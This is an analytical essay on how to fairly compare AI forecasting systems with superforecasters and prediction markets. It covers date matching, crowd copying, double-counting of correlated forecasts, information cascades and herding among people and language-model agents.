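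The superforecasters and the newer AI systems have answered no questions in common. This is a bigger problem than the age of the human forecasts, because people's unaided skill probably changed little between 2024 and 2026. The human score on market questions comes from a single round in July 2024, while AI entries have answered up to 3,076 market questions across 33 rounds. ForecastBench compares the two by measuring each against the market price, which works only if the price was as hard to beat then as it is now. If traders have since become better informed, the superforecasters' edge of 0.017 would be smaller today, and the comparison underrates the AI. It underrates the superforecasters if prices were unusually hard to beat that July.

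A fresh round would fix this, because people and current AI systems could answer the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute planned one for autumn 2026 but had published no results by early December. On November 19, after talking to people at the institute, Alexander still cited the July announcement as the evidence from ForecastBench. Full results may take years, since Dominus found that only 57 of the 2024 round's 90 market questions had settled two years later. Good Judgment would prefer a continuous public contest, with regular updates and questions that decision-makers nominate.

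The newest superforecaster result does not include an AI. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares the company's forecasts for 16 races with Polymarket's, both from the day before the election. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 and Polymarket had 0.101. Those scores assume that the Democrat won Alaska, where the count was unfinished. If the Republican won, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130.

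About four-fifths of the 0.015 gap comes from Iowa, Ohio, Michigan and Kansas. In all four states, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a better chance than Polymarket did, and the Democrat won. A single correct view, that Democrats would do better than the prices implied, could therefore explain most of the gap. That makes the gap weak evidence that superforecasters still beat markets in general.

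### One forecaster or a team

ForecastBench compares each AI system with the median of about eight people. When the Forecasting Research Institute announced an earlier update to the benchmark, a reader objected that this was unfair to the AI, since a crowd's median is usually more accurate than a given member's forecast. The reader suggested comparing one model with one superforecaster, or a crowd of models with a crowd of superforecasters. But comparing AI with a group has become standard. According to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), recent studies use "superforecaster-level" to mean the combined forecast of several experts.

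The difference can be large. If the superforecasters' forecasts on a question typically spread 13 points around their average, pooling them improves the Brier score by their variance, 0.017. That is as large as their median's whole edge over the market price, so the average superforecaster would have had no edge at all. (This treats the median as if it were an average.)

An AI system isn't a single forecaster either. Cassi's system combines several models, and *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that winning bots in Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament called a language model about 28 times per question. Those calls add much less than 28 people would, because their errors are similar. There is no obvious way to convert a number of model calls into an equivalent number of people.

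Cost is easier to compare. The superforecasters' guaranteed payments came to $39,000, or $195 for each of the 200 questions, before bonuses. The top 15 prize winners in the Metaculus tournament spent about $1.40 per question. For someone choosing which forecast to buy, it is fair to compare one AI system with a paid team, and the AI could be the better purchase even if it were slightly less accurate.

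Testing whether an AI forecasts better than an expert requires comparing individuals. Team and individual comparisons can give different answers. In the summer 2026 private tournament, Wilson found the bot and Pro teams almost level, but Pros took six of the top ten individual places.

The choice of people can matter more than their number. Karger and colleagues also surveyed 500 members of the public, who gave an average of 49 forecasts per question, about six times as many as the superforecasters. Their median forecast was still less accurate than the superforecasters' (0.121 against 0.096). In *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus notes that the public's median fell from second place on ForecastBench to 22nd in about a year, and concludes that AI forecasts better than the average member of the public. But the people surveyed received $10 and had only an hour to answer 20 questions, or three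 minutes each.

### The same date

Information can go out of date within days. On October 26, 2026, Polymarket gave the Democrat in the Kansas Senate race a 38% chance. A week later it gave 53% and the superforecasters gave 55%. The Democrat won, so the superforecasters' squared error was 0.018 lower than that of the same-day price and 0.18 lower than that of the week-old price. A panel that works for nine days has a similar problem, because some of its forecasts may be several days older than others.

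In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Igor Douven matched dates more carefully than most researchers do. He had 15 language models answer 208 questions from Manifold without searching, and compared each model with the market price at that model's training cutoff. The market was more accurate than every model. The models' Brier scores were 1.61 to 2.64 times the market's, with an average of 1.95 times. The table shows four of the models.

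| Model | Training cutoff | Questions still open at the cutoff | Model's Brier score | Market's Brier score at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | All | 0.362 | 0.222 |
| GPT-5.4 | September 2024 | 181 | 0.347 | 0.204 |
| Gemini Pro | January 2025 | 112 | 0.292 | 0.142 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 | 52 | 0.273 | 0.132 |

Matching the dates makes a big difference. GPT-5.4's score was 3.5 times that of the market's closing prices (0.098), but only 1.7 times that of its September 2024 prices.

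The match is poor for models with late cutoffs, though. By August 2025, 156 of the 208 questions had settled. For those questions, the "price at the cutoff" is the closing price, which often nearly reveals the outcome. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could only have matched that price by remembering what happened, so the comparison largely tests memory. The results for GPT-5.4 and two related models are more informative, because most questions were still open at their cutoff. Their scores were 1.61 to 1.71 times the market's.

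For the models with the earliest cutoffs, about a quarter of the markets had no bets yet. Douven used the opening probability for those markets, although the market's creator may have set it after the cutoff. When he left out the doubtful cases, every model still did worse than the market, by a factor of 1.40 to 2.68.

Douven concludes that markets are better at combining information, and that their lead doesn't come only from having more recent news. The results support this for models that work from memory. But all 15 models scored worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, so they were badly overconfident, and a market could beat them without being very good. The study can't show how a market would compare with an AI that searched the news up to the same date, as ForecastBench's leading systems do.

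### The same price, time and tools

On ForecastBench, both the AI and human forecasters could see the crowd forecast. The public's survey form displayed it just above the space for an answer. For example, the form showed a crowd forecast of 29% that a politician would blame a deepfake for losing a major election. Dominus mentions one superforecaster who moved their forecast towards that of a more confident crowd.

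The superforecasters' score therefore includes some help from the crowd, so hiding the crowd forecast from only the AI would make the test unfair. Hiding it from both is difficult, because a person can look up a market as easily as an AI can. Giving both sides equal access makes the contest fair, but a win then shows only which side did better when it could see the crowd forecast.

The superforecasters could also search the web, and they recorded their search terms and the pages they found useful. Most of the AI models in the 2024 round had no search tool, which favoured the humans. The systems on today's tournament board may use any tool, so the two sides are more evenly matched.

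Time is harder to equalize. The superforecasters had nine days, whereas the original rules gave AI developers 24 hours. A program can read hundreds of pages in a few minutes, so giving both sides equal time would mostly handicap the people. It makes more sense to give each side the time it normally takes and report the time and cost alongside the score.

### People who forecast with AI

Human forecasters now use AI as a tool. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo made their forecasts 24–28% more accurate. That model is now very old, and a current one might help more.

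Some of the gain may have come from people copying the AI's forecasts. In the 2024 ForecastBench round, GPT-4 Turbo had a Brier score of 0.128 with the crowd forecast in its prompt, close to the 0.121 scored by the public's median forecast. That median is more accurate than the typical member of the public, so many people could improve just by adopting the model's answer. The experiment shows that AI help can make people's forecasts more accurate, but not that their own judgement improved.

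A crowd gains less than its members do if they all consult the same AI. Suppose the members of a crowd have an average Brier score of 0.20 and their forecasts have a variance of 0.05, so the crowd scores 0.15. The AI improves the members' average score by 25%, to 0.15, but also makes their forecasts more similar, reducing the variance to 0.01. The crowd now scores 0.14, an improvement of only 7%.

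It's hard to say how many forecasters already work this way. Metaculus lets people use AI, so its crowd forecast probably includes AI-assisted forecasts. The documentation for ForecastBench's human surveys mentions a "suspected_LLM" field, which presumably marks answers that a language model may have written. A check like this might catch text pasted from a chatbot, but it wouldn't catch somebody who copied a probability from an AI and wrote their own explanation.

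### Bots in the crowd

AI systems also forecast and trade on their own accounts. Metaculus lets developers register an account as a bot, but under its general rules bots can't normally win prizes. This gives developers some reason to enter as a person, though that would break the rules.

Bots can move a crowd forecast a long way if they agree with one another. Suppose 60 people give forecasts spread evenly between 20% and 60%, with a median of 40%. If 40 bots join and all say 70%, the median rises to about 53%. In a market, a bot's influence depends on how much it trades, so a single well-funded bot could have more influence than hundreds of small traders.

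No one seems to have a good measurement of how much trading on Kalshi or Polymarket comes from AI. The founders' stories in Astral Codex Ten suggest that several companies trade with AI, but companies' accounts of their profits don't measure AI's share of the market.

This matters for every test that uses the price as a benchmark. In the running example, suppose AI traders add the AI's evidence to the price, improving the crowd's Brier score from 0.16 to 0.143. The edge of the AI working alone falls from −0.05 to −0.067, and the edge of the AI combining both kinds of evidence falls from 0.017 to zero. Both AIs are as accurate as before, but the price they are compared with now includes their own evidence.

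An AI's forecasts may also resemble the crowd's because the crowd copied the AI. If traders use a popular model, the market price will tend to match that model's forecasts even when the model has never seen the price. A high correlation or many exact matches would then be weaker evidence that the AI copied people.

### Recording who made the forecast

A "human crowd" in late 2026 can include people working alone, people using AI, and AI systems with their own accounts. An AI that beats such a crowd has beaten the best forecast the public could look up, but not necessarily human judgement.

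Testers who recruit their own panel can separate unaided forecasts from AI-assisted ones by asking each person for a forecast before and after using AI, and recording which model they used and what probability it gave. Karger and colleagues already collected search terms and links, so this would be a small addition. Some people will still consult an AI before giving their first forecast. Assigning people at random to work with or without AI would help, especially if the testers supervised the group without it.

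Forecasting platforms can partly separate human forecasts from AI forecasts. Metaculus could publish one median for all accounts and another that leaves out registered bots, although the second would still include people who use AI. An exchange can't work out what its price would have been without AI traders, because their absence would have changed how people traded. It could publish the share of trading that comes from automated accounts, but many of those run simple programs that don't use AI.

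A tester could also take forecasts that people made before seeing an AI's answer and measure how much they improve the AI's forecast. Doing this with superforecasters could test Good Judgment's argument that the best forecasts will come from superforecasters and AI together. If the superforecasters had already seen the AI's answer, some of what they knew independently might be missing from their forecasts, just as the models in Tiwari and colleagues' study added less to the crowd's forecast after seeing it.

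## Relying on an AI forecast that may contain the crowd's

If a good crowd has already forecast a question, someone who only wants an accurate probability can safely use an AI that copies the crowd. In the running example, the copier has an expected Brier score of 0.16, compared with 0.21 for the AI that relies only on its own evidence. If the only market is on a slightly different question, the copier may also save its user some work by finding that market and adjusting its price. When a market matches the question exactly, though, the user can read the price for free.

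Trouble starts when the user treats the copy as a second opinion.

### Counting the crowd twice

A hypothetical exporter will lose $80,000 if two governments fail to sign a trade deal this month, and can insure against that loss for $10,000. A market puts the chance of a deal at 80%. The exporter asks an AI, which gives the same estimate.

If the AI had separate evidence as good as the market's, the exporter could multiply the two sets of odds. Two forecasts of 4 to 1 would give 16 to 1, or a 94% chance of a deal. The expected loss without insurance would be about $4,700, so the insurance would be too expensive. But if the AI copied the market, the chance of a deal is still 80%, the expected loss is $16,000, and going without insurance costs the exporter $6,000 more on average than buying it.

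The mistake also shows up in the scores. Saying 94% when the chance is 80% gives an expected Brier score of

0.160 + (0.941 − 0.8)² = 0.180.

It gets worse with every further copy that the exporter counts, such as a news story quoting the same price.

| Forecasts of 80% treated as independent | Resulting probability | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.160 | −0.50 |
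| 2 | 94% | 0.180 | −0.62 |
| 3 | 98.5% | 0.194 | −0.85 |
| 4 | 99.6% | 0.198 | −1.11 |

With three copies, the log score is already worse than the −0.69 for always answering 50%. The Brier score can't get worse than 0.2, the expected score for answering 100%.

A reader can make the same mistake with an AI that improves on the market price. In the running example, if the reader multiplies the odds from the AI's combined forecasts of 90% and 63% by the market's odds again, the forecasts become 97% and 87%. The expected score worsens from 0.143 to 0.168, and the reader would have done better using the market price alone.

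Averaging the two forecasts is safer than multiplying their odds, because if the AI copied the crowd's forecast, the average is that same forecast. But averaging wastes some information when the AI is independent. If the AI and the crowd have separate evidence, each right 80% of the time, averaging gives a Brier score of 0.131 and multiplying the odds gives 0.118 (lower is better).

Readers often won't know whether the AI copied. Suppose the exporter thinks there is a 50% chance that it did, and that if it didn't, its evidence is separate from the market's and equally good. If a deal is coming, the chance that both forecasts are 80% is 0.8 for a copier and 0.64 for an independent AI. If no deal is coming, the chances are 0.2 and 0.04. Averaging each pair gives 0.72 and 0.12, which is odds of 6 to 1, or an 86% chance of a deal. Agreement is also mild evidence of copying, because two independent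 forecasters would agree only 68% of the time, so the exporter should raise the estimated chance that the AI copied from 50% to about 60%.

### Asking the AI twice

A user can ask for one forecast before the AI sees any market price and another afterwards. The first is more useful to combine with the price. When Tiwari and colleagues showed models an outside forecast, its correlation with the models' forecasts rose from 0.60 to 0.84, and those forecasts added less information to it.

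It matters that the AI forecasts before it sees the market price, because it can't reliably ignore a number it has already read. If the AI can search the web, its user also has to keep it from finding the price there.

The second forecast shows how the AI uses the price. If the AI first forecasts 70%, then learns that the market is at 80%, it should go up to about 90% if its evidence is separate from the traders'. Moving to 80% could mean that it dropped its own evidence, or that it correctly recognized that its 70% came from the same news the traders had read. A user can't tell which happened from one question, but a user who keeps both forecasts on many questions can later check which combination would have scored best.

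It also helps to ask for a list of every source that contained a probability or an expert's prediction, and where each one got it. Five pages may all repeat one price. The list may be incomplete, so a more direct check is to run the question again with a different price in the prompt. If the AI's forecast drops from 80% to 61% when the supplied price drops from 80% to 60%, it depends almost entirely on the price. (This works only if the AI can't look up the real one.)

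### When there is no crowd to copy

For many decisions, none of these checks is needed because no crowd forecast exists. The company worried about its supplier is a typical case. Few outsiders have heard of the supplier, and the most useful evidence may be late deliveries that only the company's staff know about. An AI can't find that evidence by searching, so it will miss it unless it sees the delivery records. The company could make its own small crowd by asking several employees for separate forecasts before they discuss the question.

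Even if a market exists for a long-range question, its price may not be a good probability. At an interest rate of 4%, a guaranteed dollar in ten years is worth about 68 cents today, so a ten-year contract on an event that is certain to happen could sell for 68 cents if the exchange pays no interest. Long-range forecasts also can't be scored until the questions resolve, which for the 7% forecast on halving the rate of colds means waiting until 2040.

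A conditional question is about what will happen if somebody takes a particular action, for example whether a customer will leave if the company raises its prices. The company can't both raise its prices and not raise them, so nobody can score a forecast for the case that doesn't happen. An AI can sometimes build a conditional forecast from two market prices. If the prices imply a 30% chance of a strike and a 12% chance of a strike followed by a bankruptcy, the chance of bankruptcy given a strike is 12/30, or 40%. But if the 12% should have been 9%, the correct answer is 30%, so a 3-point error in the price causes a 10-point error in the forecast. The 40% also doesn't mean that the strike would *cause* the bankruptcy, since workers may be more likely to strike at a company that is already failing.

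New kinds of risk are hard to include in a test because they have no history to calculate a frequency from and are usually unlikely in any given year. If the true chance is 1% and the AI forecasts 3%, the error adds only 0.0004 to its expected Brier score, but the difference might matter a great deal to a government deciding how much to spend on prevention.

### Why scores on market questions may not carry over

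*AIA Forecaster* urges particular caution about applying results an AI achieved with market prices to subjects that have none. One reason is that any accuracy the AI gained by copying prices disappears when there are no prices. Another is that questions with markets are unusual. Somebody found them interesting enough to bet on, wrote clear rules for settling them, and could expect news coverage before the deadline.

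Paleka and colleagues show that the selection of questions can be narrow. Half of the 6,402 ForecastBench questions in their breakdown came from the conflict database ACLED. Sports made up 27% of the 2,027 questions from markets and forecasting platforms, and just over half of those from Polymarket. Manifold also has many personal questions, such as whether the question's author will go to the gym today. They see little evidence that an AI that scores well on such questions will forecast well in general.

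No study seems to have directly measured how an AI's accuracy changes when no market exists. The closest experiments hide the market price on questions that have one. When AIA Forecaster could search, hiding the price worsened its Brier score by only 0.010. That result is encouraging but probably close to the best case, because the news on those questions was good enough for a market to form.

Tiwari and colleagues provide some evidence from outside markets, using 520 questions about statistics. Adding language models' forecasts to a statistical forecast improved its Brier score from 0.174 to 0.169. The models made their forecasts without seeing any outside forecast. The gain was clearly above zero only for US economic data and was close to zero for weather and share prices.

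Even here an AI can score respectably without judging the particular case. Murphy calculated that ACLED's counts rose in 23% of the relevant ForecastBench questions and rose tenfold in practically none. A forecaster who always answers 23% to the first kind of question and 0% to the second has an expected Brier score of about 0.18 on the first and almost 0 on the second. An AI can copy a historical frequency much as it can copy a market price, but new kinds of risk have no historical frequency to copy.

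Good Judgment has compared language models with superforecasters on its clients' questions, including some about emerging risks and problems with little data. The company, which sells the superforecasters' work, says the models have not matched them, but it gives no scores and acknowledges that the sample is small.

A company can run its own test on private questions that settle quickly, such as whether a shipment will arrive by Friday. It would need about 165 independent questions to have an 80% chance of telling the AI in the running example, which scored 0.21, from somebody who always answers 50%. A small company might take years to collect that many, but a large one could do it in a month.

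### Cascades and slow updates

Copying can also make the crowd less accurate. The extreme case is an information cascade, in which people ignore their own evidence because of what others have already said.

A cascade can start with very few people. Suppose people take turns to say whether an event will happen. Each has private evidence that is right 70% of the time, and hears the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them. The first two people say yes. The third person's evidence points to no, but the two yeses outweigh it, so the third also says yes. The fourth person learns nothing from the third's answer, so is in the same position. Everyone from then on says yes, whatever their own evidence.

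The first two people are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. If they disagree, their answers cancel out and the next two people start afresh. (This assumes that people trust their own evidence when it is a toss-up.) So the chance that the crowd settles on the wrong answer is

0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 16%,

even if a thousand people take part. If a hundred of them had answered separately, the majority would almost never have been wrong.

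Probabilities reveal more than yes-or-no answers. If the first person says 70% and the second says 84%, the third can work out that both had favourable evidence and add their own. A complete cascade is therefore less likely on a forecasting platform. But this works only if people can tell which forecasts contain new evidence. Somebody who sees ten forecasts of 80% and doesn't know that nine are copies will make the exporter's mistake.

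Bots that copy a crowd's forecast can also slow its response to news. Suppose a platform publishes the average forecast of 50 people and 50 bots. The people all say 40%, and the bots copy the published average. News arrives and all the people move to 60%. The average rises only to 50%, because the bots are still at 40%. When the bots copy the new average, it rises to 55%, then 57.5%, and so on. The platform appears to have 100 forecasters, but its average draws on the evidence of only 50 and responds to news more slowly than the people's average would alone.

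### The Grossman and Stiglitz argument

Copying may also discourage people from gathering evidence. In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued that a market price can't reflect all available information if that information costs money to collect. If it did, nobody could profit by doing research, so nobody would pay for it, and the price would have nothing to reflect. Prices must therefore stay inaccurate enough to repay the people who do the research.

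A trader might spend $1,000 on research, conclude that an event has an 80% chance, and find contracts at 50 cents. If the trader can buy 10,000 of them at that price, the expected profit is $3,000 before the cost of the research. But if AI systems watch for informed buyers and copy them, they might push the price up to 75 cents after the trader's first 1,000 contracts. The trader then expects to make 30 cents on each of the first 1,000 contracts and 5 cents on each of the other 9,000, or $750 in all. That doesn't cover the cost of the research, so next time the trader skips the research and the price stays at 50 cents.

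An AI that only reads the price to answer a question doesn't do this damage, because it takes no profit from the trader. The argument applies to AI systems that copy trades, and perhaps to bots that take prize money from people who did original research for a forecasting contest. The damage is also limited, because research becomes more profitable as prices get less accurate, and some traders will return to it.

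AI can also encourage research by making it cheaper. If the trader's research had cost $8 instead of $1,000, it would have been worth doing even with the copiers around. The evidence from financial markets is mixed. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) cites work by Weller finding that algorithmic trading reduced information gathering, and other work finding that it helped prices absorb news or that abundant data made prices more informative. It is not yet known which effect will be larger in prediction markets.

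### Experiments on people who see others' estimates

Experiments with people show that seeing others' estimates can harm a crowd's judgment even when everyone is trying to be accurate. For *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12. Each student answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006, and gave five estimates for each. On two questions they saw nobody else's estimates, on two they saw the group's average after each round, and on two they saw everyone's estimates. The researchers paid students for accuracy, not for agreeing with each other.

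When the students saw others' estimates, their own moved closer together, but the group's error didn't fall significantly. The correct answer also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, and the students became more confident. This is bad for anybody relying on the group, because close agreement looks like a sign of accuracy. Lorenz and colleagues warn that advice that only seems independent could mislead a decision-maker.

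*The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2014) reports a more favourable result. The study asked American students 16 similar questions, with 92 to 96 students in each of three conditions. In two of the conditions, groups of 8 to 10 saw one another's estimates and discussed each question online for 90 seconds. These students' second estimates were significantly more accurate than their first on 12 of the 16 questions. Students who worked alone didn't improve significantly on any.

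Two differences between the studies help reconcile their results. Gürçay and colleagues let people exchange reasons, so somebody who knew a relevant fact could share it, while the students in Zurich saw only numbers. The 12 improvements were in individuals' errors, whereas Lorenz and colleagues measured the group's error. If people's estimates become too similar, the group's error can grow even as individuals' errors shrink.

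Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, found this among people forecasting company earnings. They worked with Estimize, a website where professionals and amateurs predicted earnings per share and could normally see one another's forecasts. In 2015, the website hid these forecasts from randomly chosen users on randomly chosen stocks. The researchers paired each "blind" forecast with one made within 24 hours by another user who could see the forecasts.

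Users who could see other forecasts were slightly more accurate individually, but their forecasts varied about 11% less. The average of forecasts made without seeing others was closer to the truth than the average of forecasts made after seeing them on 62 of 103 earnings announcements. Da and Huang report a p-value below 0.0001 for this result, but a simple sign test on those counts gives about 0.02, so the evidence is weaker than the reported p-value suggests.

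They also compared the same people's forecasts before and after the website revealed the other forecasts. Of 13 stocks, the average of the blind forecasts was more accurate for 10, the average of the revised forecasts was more accurate for 2, and the two tied for 1. Most of the differences were tiny. For Facebook, the average was off by 2.27 cents a share before users revised their forecasts and 2.36 cents afterwards.

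The results convinced Estimize to start hiding other users' forecasts in November 2015. Its average had beaten Wall Street's on 57% of announcements before the experiment, and beat it on 64% in the following year. Other changes may have contributed, but the rise is consistent with the experiment's results. The experiment mainly kept Estimize's own average from influencing the forecasts that went into it. Blind users could still see Wall Street's average, so another crowd could still influence them.

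Seeing other forecasts can help as well as harm. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect depends on how centralized the influence is and how the first estimates are distributed. Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?* summarizes an online experiment in which decentralized networks improved a group's estimates and centralized ones made them worse. If thousands of forecasters consult the same AI model, that model is very central, and its mistakes could spread to all of them.

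### AI systems that see one another's choices

AI systems can also herd. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 13 language models recommend songs based on the songs' lyrics. Each model played thousands of listeners, who took turns. In some runs, the listeners saw how many recommendations each song had already received. The researchers compared the results with those of an older experiment in which people downloaded songs.

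Seeing the counts moved the models' recommendations further from their independent choices than it had moved people's. The average distance was about nine times as large for the models as for people when the songs were in random order, and four times as large when the most popular came first. In 15 of 16 human groups, popularity later moved back towards the songs people liked independently, but the models showed no consistent correction of this kind.

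This is only indirect evidence about forecasting. There is no correct choice of song, nobody rewarded the models for accuracy, and every group used a single model. The human experiment also used recordings instead of lyrics. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 was close to the human level when the most popular songs came first. Much stronger models have come out since.

Galanis ran a test that is closer to forecasting. Three AI agents traded a contract that paid 1 or 0. No agent had enough private information to work out the answer alone, but together they did. Each had to infer what the others knew from how the price moved, which a forecaster that only copies others never does. In theory, rational traders would always bring the price to the right answer.

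The median market gave the correct outcome a probability of almost 1 in the two easiest versions, 0.73 in a harder one, and 0.5 in the hardest, where agents had to reason about what others had inferred from others. The first tests used 1,772 markets and fairly small models. Galanis then ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did better on every version except the hardest. In that version, they gave the wrong outcome a high probability less often and stayed near 0.5 more often.

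People have similar trouble with this kind of reasoning, so the results don't show that AI traders are worse than human ones. But in the hardest version, the starting price also affected the outcome, even though Galanis chose it arbitrarily and it contained no information.
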